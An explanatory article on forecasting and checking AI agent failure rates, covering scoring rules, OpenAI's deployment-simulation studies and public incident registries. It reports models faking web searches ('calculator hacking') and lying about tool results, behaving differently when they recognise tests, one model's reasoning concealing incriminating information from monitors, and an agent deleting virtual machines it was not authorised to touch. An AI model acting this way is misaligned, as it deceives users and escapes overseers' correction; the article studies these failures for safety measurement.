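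A forecaster has little excuse for describing the probability of a recurring failure, such as a deletion, with only a word like "low". For an unprecedented catastrophe, adding a broad range to the word, as in "low (0.1% to 2%)", would at least show readers what the forecaster means. If experts can't agree on even a broad range, publishing their separate estimates would be more informative than a shared adjective.

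### The invented company's forecast in full

The company's forecaster could write:

> We estimate a 13% chance of at least one unrecoverable, unauthorised deletion of production data over the next year, across 50,000 tasks. This assumes that the agent and backups do not change and that permission limits stay on all year. The 95% range, which accounts only for sampling error in the tests, is about 2% to 40%. We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on two deletions in 20,000 test tasks and we have not measured how many deletions our backups could reverse.

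The range comes from repeating the calculation behind the 13% with each end of the Poisson interval for the two test deletions, 0.6 and 18 a year. The expected number of unrecoverable deletions is then between 0.017 and 0.51, which gives a chance of about 2% to 40% of at least one.

Every other number in the calculation is treated as exact. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Uncertainty that the range omits | If the assumption is wrong | Effect on the forecast |
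|---|---|---|
| Share of deletions that are unrecoverable (assumed 10%) | It is 5%, or 20% | 7%, or 24% |
| Deletions in tasks without permission limits (assumed 20% of the total) | They are half of all deletions | 24% |
| Effectiveness of the limits where they apply (assumed 90%) | It is 70% | 20% |
| Reviewers found every deletion in the test | They found half | 24% |
| The two test deletions were independent | Deletions always come in pairs | The range widens to between less than 1% and 54% |

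Several of these errors could occur together. If 20% of deletions were unrecoverable and half of all deletions came from tasks without limits, the chance would be 42%, without allowing for luck in the test. The table also leaves out changes that are harder to quantify, such as real tasks that differ from the test tasks or a vendor's unannounced update to the model.

The easiest way to improve the forecast is probably to practise restoring data. If 10 of 100 realistic practice restores failed, the 95% interval for the unrecoverable share would be about 5% to 18%. With everything else unchanged, the forecast would then be between 7% and 22%. Practice restores would not reduce the uncertainty from having seen only two deletions.

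## Checking forecasts against failure rates in production

Suppose the invented company has finished its first year with permission limits. The forecast was 1.4 deletions, and the reviewers counted 3, all recoverable. Even if the forecast was correct, there would be 3 or more deletions 17% of the time, so the higher count is not strong evidence that the forecast was wrong.

The count doesn't show whether the limits worked. The chance of exactly 3 deletions in a year is 11% if the expected number is 1.4 and 14% if it is still 5, so the count slightly favours the forecast that ignored the limits. The company would learn more about this from the blocked deletions in its logs.

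One year's count of a single failure mode is weak evidence of whether a forecast was accurate, so forecasters need to pool results. Suppose ten similar companies each forecast 1.4 deletions, or 14 in total, and together counted 30. If the forecasts were right, the chance of 30 or more would be about 1 in 7,000. It would be higher if many of the deletions shared a cause, such as one faulty model update.

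### Calibration and discrimination

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose 20 of 100 companies permanently lose data in a year, and three forecasters had each estimated every company's probability of such a loss beforehand.

- Ana gave all 100 companies 20%.
- Bilal gave 80% to 20 companies whose agents could reach the backups, and 5% to the other 80. Of the 20 companies, 16 lost data. Of the 80, 4 did.
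- Chen picked out the same 20 companies but gave them 40%, and gave the others 2.5%.

Ana and Bilal are both perfectly calibrated, but Ana's forecasts have no discrimination, meaning she doesn't give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens. Chen discriminates as well as Bilal, but Chen's probabilities are half what they should be.

A reliability diagram shows how well forecasts are calibrated. The forecaster groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots each group's average forecast against the share of its events that happened. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal. Chen's two points would lie above it, one at 40% forecast and 80% observed, the other at 2.5% forecast and 5% observed.

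Each point on a calibration plot needs to be based on many forecasts. Even if 20 independent events are each correctly forecast at 13%, there is a 6% chance that none of them happens and an 11% chance that five or more do.

### Scoring rules and baselines

A scoring rule combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

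Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecaster | Calibrated | Discriminates | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bilal | Yes | Yes | 0.07 | 0.26 |
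| Chen | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Ana has the worst scores despite being perfectly calibrated. Anyone who noticed Chen's error could correct it by doubling the probabilities, but no adjustment to Ana's forecasts would show which companies are risky.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property: if the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, someone who believed 13% would expect their best score from reporting 0%.

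The Brier and log scores differ most for rare events. If a failure happens after one forecaster gave it a 1-in-1,000 chance and another gave it 1 in a million, both get a Brier penalty of almost 1, but their log penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. The log score is therefore better for identifying forecasters who were far too confident that a failure would not happen.

A forecast of zero gets an infinite log penalty if the event happens. One common way to avoid zeros is to add half a failure to the failure count and one task to the total, so that K failures in N tasks become a rate of (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). A test with no deletions in 20,000 tasks would then give a forecast of about 1 in 40,000.

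A forecaster can get a good score without skill or knowledge of the agent. If an agent fails in 1 task in 10,000, forecasting 0% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.0001. A forecast should therefore beat a simple baseline, such as the overall average or last year's rate. Ana's forecast of 20% for everyone is one such baseline. Bilal's Brier score is 56% lower than Ana's, and Chen's is 36% lower.

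When the forecast is a failure rate and the outcome is a count, forecasters can use a likelihood score. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N tasks, it is

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

This is the log score added up over all the tasks. For the invented company's 3 deletions in 50,000 tasks, the forecast of 1.4 deletions scores 32.85 and the old forecast of 5 scores 32.63. The old forecast scores slightly better, as before, but the difference is far too small to show which forecast is more accurate.

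### How Deployment Simulation works

An AI developer with millions of users can run this kind of check on far more data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
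2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list.
4. Have an AI grader check each reply for every kind on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Unlike constructed scenarios, the sampled conversations contain risky situations about as often as users bring them up.

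Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations covered four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so their main results are about a chatbot with some tools, not agents that work through long tasks.

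They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first was that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The second came from OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, which reuse conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. To turn those test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results for three earlier models. Three points are few for fitting a line, so this baseline was fairly weak.

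### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Researchers who already know the outcome can adjust a method until it fits, even unintentionally. Williams and colleagues therefore publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and scoring rule in advance. They dated the first registration 6 March 2026 and described it as coming before release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. The difference hardly matters, because the conversations they later measured began on 12 March.

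After release, the researchers improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the results, although they were not made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found and corrected two errors in their baselines.

The next table gives the p-values for each version. Each p-value is the chance of seeing results at least this favourable to the simulation if it had no real advantage.

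| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered in April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In the final version, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It did better than the older tests, but the researchers caution against treating this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One correction fixed a wrongly copied rate for GPT-5.2, which had made the no-change baseline look much worse than it was. The researchers published all three versions, so readers can see how much depended on a single number.

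OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and observed rates for 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three releases. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight line. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

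But a high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The correlation is evidence that the simulation can separate common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but last year's GPT-5.2 rates already did that.

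The simulation predicted changes better than the older tests did. For harmful content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses were in one category, extremism, where they found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7.

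The simulation's forecasts were also closer than the no-change baseline in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. The comparison in those 11 categories is biased toward the simulation, because selecting categories that changed this much guarantees that a no-change forecast is wrong by at least the same factor. Nobody knows at release which categories those will be.

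### Calculator hacking and the other large errors

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT conversations among the models studied. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search found the behaviour, so they could have used this method to detect it before launch.

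The simulation was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do it.

| Category (per 100,000 replies) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It implied that the rate would fall by about 85%, but the rate tripled. This miss doesn't count against the 12 out of 13 result, which covers only harmful content. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

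The likelihood score penalizes errors in common categories more heavily. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but it worsened the simulation's score more than the 21-fold miss did, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Together these two misses outweighed the large gain on lying about tools. With fabricated facts excluded, the simulation would have beaten the baseline on average. A developer who cares most about rare and severe failures would need to give them extra weight.

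To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own users. Apart from chance, any gap between the results and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Comparing the two simulations shows how much the choice of conversations mattered.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation was inaccurate mainly because its software ran the model differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is fairly encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

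In a typical category, the failure rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to OpenAI's instructions to the model. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think using only the most recent ones might work better.

The registered forecasts were single numbers, not ranges, so the study can't show whether OpenAI knows how uncertain its forecasts are. A reader could build a rough range from the past errors, but it would have to be wide enough to allow for an occasional miss by a factor of 20.

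### Later forecasts

In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI published simulated failure rates for GPT-5.5 and warned that some were significantly biased. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the model's real rates, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI could probably have avoided this problem by keeping the old setup running until it had scored the forecasts, and it has promised to make this a priority.

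OpenAI changed its forecasting method for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. It simulated both the old and the new model and reported the difference between them, so that errors affecting both would cancel. Suppose the invented company's agent deletes data in 1 task in 10,000, but a simulation finds only half of those deletions. If a new model's simulated rate is 40% lower than the old model's, the company should forecast 0.6 deletions per 10,000 tasks. The missed deletions cancel out only if the simulation misses the same share for both models.

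In the new forecasts, disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI's statistical test would flag about one unchanged category in ten by chance and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two of the reported changes may be noise.

### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. Williams and colleagues used three methods to look for signs of this in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test or a real user. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for misaligned behaviour, and for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

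| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulation | Constructed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning mentions grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The constructed tests were easy to spot because of features such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some real users also set off the detector, often because they were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulated conversations look real because they are real except for the last reply.

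This advantage seems smaller for newer models working as agents. In simulated coding tasks reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, and these cases were otherwise typical, its measured failure rate would be only about 10% too low, which is small compared with the method's other errors. A greater concern is that a model could recognise a test without writing that down. The same document reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor did and includes less incriminating information in it.

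### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is about.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the result that the command would probably have returned. It can draw on four things:

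- a record of what happened when the earlier model did the task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it can actually run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- access to network services that allows it to read but not to change anything

The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; random guessing would give 50%. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a stronger judge might have noticed more. In the later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated run about 42% of the time.

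OpenAI grades agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. At level 3, an agent does something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In the simulation for GPT-5.5, both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor reached level 3 in about 0.01% of cases.

OpenAI forecast a rise in level 3 behaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol, and then saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. Among OpenAI's published results, this comes closest to checking a forecast of severe failures by a coding agent. But OpenAI's description gives no rates for the real use, and some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of the same model, which makes the forecast easier.

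One real case closely resembles the invented company's failure mode. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

OpenAI then forecast an improvement for Astra. In 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. If the flags were independent and chance were the only source of error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

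The monitor's assessments rely partly on the model's written reasoning, so some of the fall could come from reasoning that reveals less about the model's behaviour. Highly destructive actions, however, are usually visible without it. OpenAI presents these results as evidence about its own internal use, since other companies give agents different work.

### A version for outsiders

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts without OpenAI's private conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of the chats, then compared the failure rates in the new replies with those in OpenAI's production data.

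The public chats worked surprisingly well given their age. In the main study's comparison, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests using the public chats revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although no model in the original chats showed this behavior.

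For an agent forecaster, Sheahan and Carroll's most important result is that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories that seemed most closely tied to agents' work as in the others. These six include false claims to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two messages from the user, so they contain little that resembles a long task with tools. The researchers call for public collections of agents' work, which outsiders would need to make such forecasts for coding agents.

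Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the model was uncertain in the first place.

Researchers can also use public chats to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 chats and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour, the ranking from the chats was almost identical to the ranking from Petri. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

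### Graders, harm and rare failures

In all of these studies, an AI grader determines what counts as a failure, both in the forecast and in the outcome, so the two rates can agree even if both are wrong. For example, if the grader misses half of all lies about tools both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

OpenAI has checked its monitor for coding agents against human labels. In repeated runs on 21 real transcripts that people had rated level 3, the monitor gave a rating of level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It did worse on kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. The lower ratings matter because reviewers mainly read cases flagged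 at levels 3 and 4.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations and concluded that there was probably none more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is that the search caught calculator hacking, but calculator hacking was unusually common.

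These forecasts also measure behaviour rather than harm. A reply that breaks OpenAI's rules may never reach the user, because other safeguards can block it. At Astra's simulated rate, the invented company would expect about 31 level 3 flags a year in its 50,000 tasks. To estimate how many databases it would lose, it would also need to know how often the flagged action was a deletion, whether its permission limits would block a deletion and whether the backups would work.

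Even an accurate simulation can be misleading if conditions change. People may use a more capable model for different work, new tools may create new ways to fail, and the developer may fix a problem that the simulation revealed.

The method can't measure the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. With permission limits in place, the invented company expects an unrecoverable deletion in about 1 task in 360,000, so even a simulation on OpenAI's scale might not contain one.

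Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which resembles the extreme-value and importance-sampling methods for rare failures. But no sampling method will find a failure in old conversations if that failure depends on a tool the old model never had.

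## What public incident records can and cannot show

OpenAI can compare its forecasts with its own production data, but almost nobody else can. A customer, insurer or regulator who wants to check a forecast about an agent usually has to start from public incident records. These are good evidence that a failure can happen, but they don't reliably show how often it does.

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who is counting. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. An OECD monitor counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged over 300 a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. At 300 a month, it would record about ten times as many incidents in a year as the AI Incident Database did in 2025.

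The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, and its editors group news reports by event. The OECD's monitor instead starts from clusters of news articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that some of these clusters describe a broader story rather than a single incident.

### From a count to a rate

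For any one kind of failure, the number of public records is

records = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that become public × records per failure

A forecaster wants the failure rate, but usually only the number of recorded incidents is public. Suppose recorded deletions by coding agents double in a year. If agents did four times as many tasks and the same share of deletions reached the news, the failure rate halved. If agents did the same number of tasks but the share of deletions that reached the news doubled, the failure rate stayed the same.

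Companies seldom publish how many tasks their agents do, so researchers use substitute measures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it uses the number of people who have bookmarked the main open-source programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older bookmarks counting for less. Bookmarks may show that interest is growing, but twice as many bookmarks doesn't necessarily mean twice as many deepfakes.

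The share of failures that become public is even harder to estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that databases relying on the news over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Developers can also miss their own incidents. Anthropic took months to notice the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. METR likewise can't rule out cases much more severe than the 44 in its catalogue.

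Comparing two lists can sometimes show roughly how many cases are missing from both. Suppose one list has 60 deletions, another has 40, and 24 are on both. The second list includes 24 of the first list's 60, or 40%. If the lists are independent, it also includes about 40% of all deletions, so there were about 100 in total, and about 24 are on neither list. But two lists that draw on the same news sites will overlap more than independent ones, which makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues don't use the duplicates in their Agent Incident Registry to estimate how many cases are missing, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample.

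Multiple reports of the same incident can lead to overcounting. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, so counting each report as an incident would have given a total more than four times too high.

Public attention also changes over time. TIME attributes part of the recent rise in recorded incidents to more media attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an opposite effect, in which failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, so more of them go unreported. It considers this effect probably much larger. If so, incidents are increasing faster than the records suggest, although the failure rate could still be falling.

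Incident counts for recent months are usually too low, because an incident can take days or months to reach a database. Researchers can correct for this if they know the usual delay. For example, if 60% of incidents normally appear within three months, and 30 incidents from the past three months have been recorded so far, the eventual total for those months will probably be at least 50.

### The Agent Incident Registry's percentages

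By September 2026, Kumar and colleagues' registry had 487 records. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage depends heavily on who publishes incident reports, so it doesn't mean that 24% of agent failures cause harm.

One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). The usual 95% interval around the 24% is 20% to 29%, but that calculation assumes the records are independent. When the researchers resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. Neither interval accounts for failures that never became public.

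The main reason for these swings is that the registry combines two kinds of case:

- **Research cases:** Researchers demonstrated an attack or reported a weakness to the vendor. Only 3 of these 242 cases involved realised harm.
- **Field cases:** Someone observed a real attack, or the agent failed without any attacker. Of these 94 cases, 78 involved realised harm.

If researchers published twice as many similar demonstrations and reports, the overall share would fall from 24% to about 15% without any agent becoming safer.

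The same mixture explains most of the apparent effect of autonomy on harm. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems, but splitting the records removes most of this difference.

| Level of autonomy | Harm in all records | Harm in field cases | Harm in research cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Acts with human approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
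| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most field cases involve harm and hardly any research cases do. Fully autonomous systems have a high overall share of harmful cases because more than half of their records are field cases, compared with 8% for assistants. This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, because fully autonomous agents could fail ten times as often per task as assistants, and we couldn't tell from the registry without knowing how many tasks each kind of agent did.

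The registry is also poor evidence of how well mitigations work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't include information on how any safeguard performed, and companies rarely announce that a safeguard prevented an incident. Kumar and colleagues searched in English. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could have affected which cases they collected and how they classified them.

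### What the records can still show

A single well-documented case refutes a claim that something can't happen. After the PocketOS and Replit deletions, no vendor can credibly claim that a coding agent with access to live data has no chance of deleting it. For this purpose, the quality of the evidence matters more than the number of cases. Every record in the registry has a supporting quotation, but a quotation proves only that someone made a claim, and 30 of the records rely on second-hand reports.

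Records can also expose failure modes that are missing from a forecast. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests that each hide an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for, and 87 of them caused actual harm. A company that based its list of failure modes on those tests would leave out accidental deletion.

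Sometimes records can also provide a lower bound on the failure rate. This requires a ceiling on exposure, meaning an amount of use that the agent can't have exceeded. Suppose a vendor's coding agent has 200,000 subscribers (all figures here are invented) and each subscription allows at most 300 tasks a year. The agent can't have done more than 60 million tasks that year. If public records contain 12 confirmed deletions by this agent, then

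failure rate that year ≥ 12 ÷ 60 million = 1 in 5 million tasks

Unreported deletions and unused subscriptions could only make the true figure higher. The year may have been unusually bad by chance, so a careful forecaster would calculate a 95% lower bound on the underlying rate. For a Poisson count of 12, the bound is 6.9, which gives about 1 in 8.7 million.

This is enough to reject some forecasts. If the vendor had forecast 1 deletion in 50 million tasks, it should have expected at most 1.2 deletions that year. Under that forecast, the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 160 million if deletions were independent.

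But the bound does little to check the invented company's original estimate of 1 in 10,000. If that rate applied to all 60 million tasks, there would have been 6,000 deletions, and only 1 in 500 of them would have become public. Companies may keep nearly all their deletions private, this company's work may be much riskier than average, or the vendor may have sold many subscriptions that nobody used. The public records don't show which explanation is right.

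A lower bound also fails if some counted cases are false. If 4 of the 12 deletions turned out to be duplicates or another agent's work, the first bound would drop to 1 in 7.5 million. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that under-reporting is so common that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is plausible for broad totals, but a few mistaken records could make up most of the count for a rare and specific failure, so someone has to check each record.

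### Forecasting the AI Incident Database

A 2025 project forecasted yearly incident totals in the AI Incident Database up to 2030. It fitted a Poisson regression to past totals, giving recent years more weight and allowing the growth rate to change in 2021. A second model divided each total among seven risk areas, such as misinformation and malicious use. Simulations produced 90% prediction intervals.

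The forecasters tested their method by predicting each of three past years from earlier data only.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

All three forecasts were too low, by 16 incidents on average. A simple baseline, the average of the last three years scaled up by recent growth, was off by 26 on average. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024.

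The evidence for the prediction intervals is weaker still. The forecasters adjusted the width of the intervals until they covered all three years, then described them as well calibrated. This was not an independent test, because they tuned and checked the intervals on the same years. Three years would also be too few for an independent test, because intervals that each had only a 70% chance of containing the outcome would still cover all three years 34% of the time.

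For 2030, the median forecast is 1,902 incidents, with an interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The project describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase over 2025, but its baseline is the 2024 total of 215. Compared with the project's own forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold. The increase is also partly assumed, since the method prevents the forecast for any risk area from falling.

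Stanford HAI's later count of 362 incidents for 2025 is 20% higher than the forecast of 302, but the comparison is rough because Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents for 2024 while the forecasters had 215. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's figures, including those for past years, keep changing. The rule for resolving this kind of forecast therefore needs to specify the date for reading the total.

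A perfect forecast of this total would predict how many incidents the database will record, which could help its editors plan their work. A company could not use it to judge whether agents are becoming more dangerous, and the forecasters list estimating the rate of harm as future work. In their category for safety failures and limitations of AI systems, the closest to accidental deletion, incidents rise from 40 in 2024 to a median forecast of 206 in 2030. If the use of AI grew tenfold over the same period and nothing else in the reporting changed, the failure rate would have roughly halved.

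### Fields with better records

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, and the state also has records of the miles driven. Pan and colleagues could therefore calculate rates from 479 disengagements and estimate how each company's rate changed from month to month. The intervals below are calculated from their results and allow for clustering.

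| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's 2% monthly decline is about 1.9 standard errors from zero before allowing for clustering, which is borderline significant. Allowing for clustering reduces this to 1.3, so the decline could easily be chance. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

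Disengagement records count takeovers, not crashes, and they miss anything dangerous a car does when no one takes over. Differences in routes may also explain some of the gaps between companies. Still, an outsider can use these records to calculate a rate for a defined event, which no one can do with public records of coding agents.

Airlines and regulators know roughly how many flights there are, but they can't calculate a reliable incident rate from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System because it depends on pilots, controllers and others choosing to report. NASA merges reports of the same incident and warns that the reports can't show the total frequency or a stable trend, as Kumar and colleagues note. If a safety campaign persuaded twice as many pilots to report near misses, the count would double even if flying were no more dangerous. The reports are more useful for finding hazards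 that an airline can then investigate with its own data.

Software security has public forecasts that people can check against outcomes. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a new score for each flaw every day. People can check whether the scores are calibrated by comparing them with the attempted attacks that security companies' sensors record.

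EPSS doesn't need a count of the computers with each flaw, because it forecasts whether any attack will be observed, not how many there will be per computer. Its score therefore doesn't give a particular company's chance of being attacked. The sensors also miss some attacks, especially new kinds they can't yet recognise, so a forecast can match the recorded outcomes and still be too low.

A similar system for agents might forecast whether a given version of a coding agent will delete someone's production data within 30 days. It would need a shared list of agent versions and failure modes, and a way to detect deletions across many companies. Public incident databases can't provide that detection, because they record a deletion only if someone discloses it.

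### What reporting rules require

New laws will give governments more information about AI incidents but will do little to help outsiders estimate failure rates for ordinary agents.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for harmful patterns as one aim. The guidance was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many reports will probably start later too, because the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems. An ordinary coding agent may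 never be covered, since the high-risk category mainly includes sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure.

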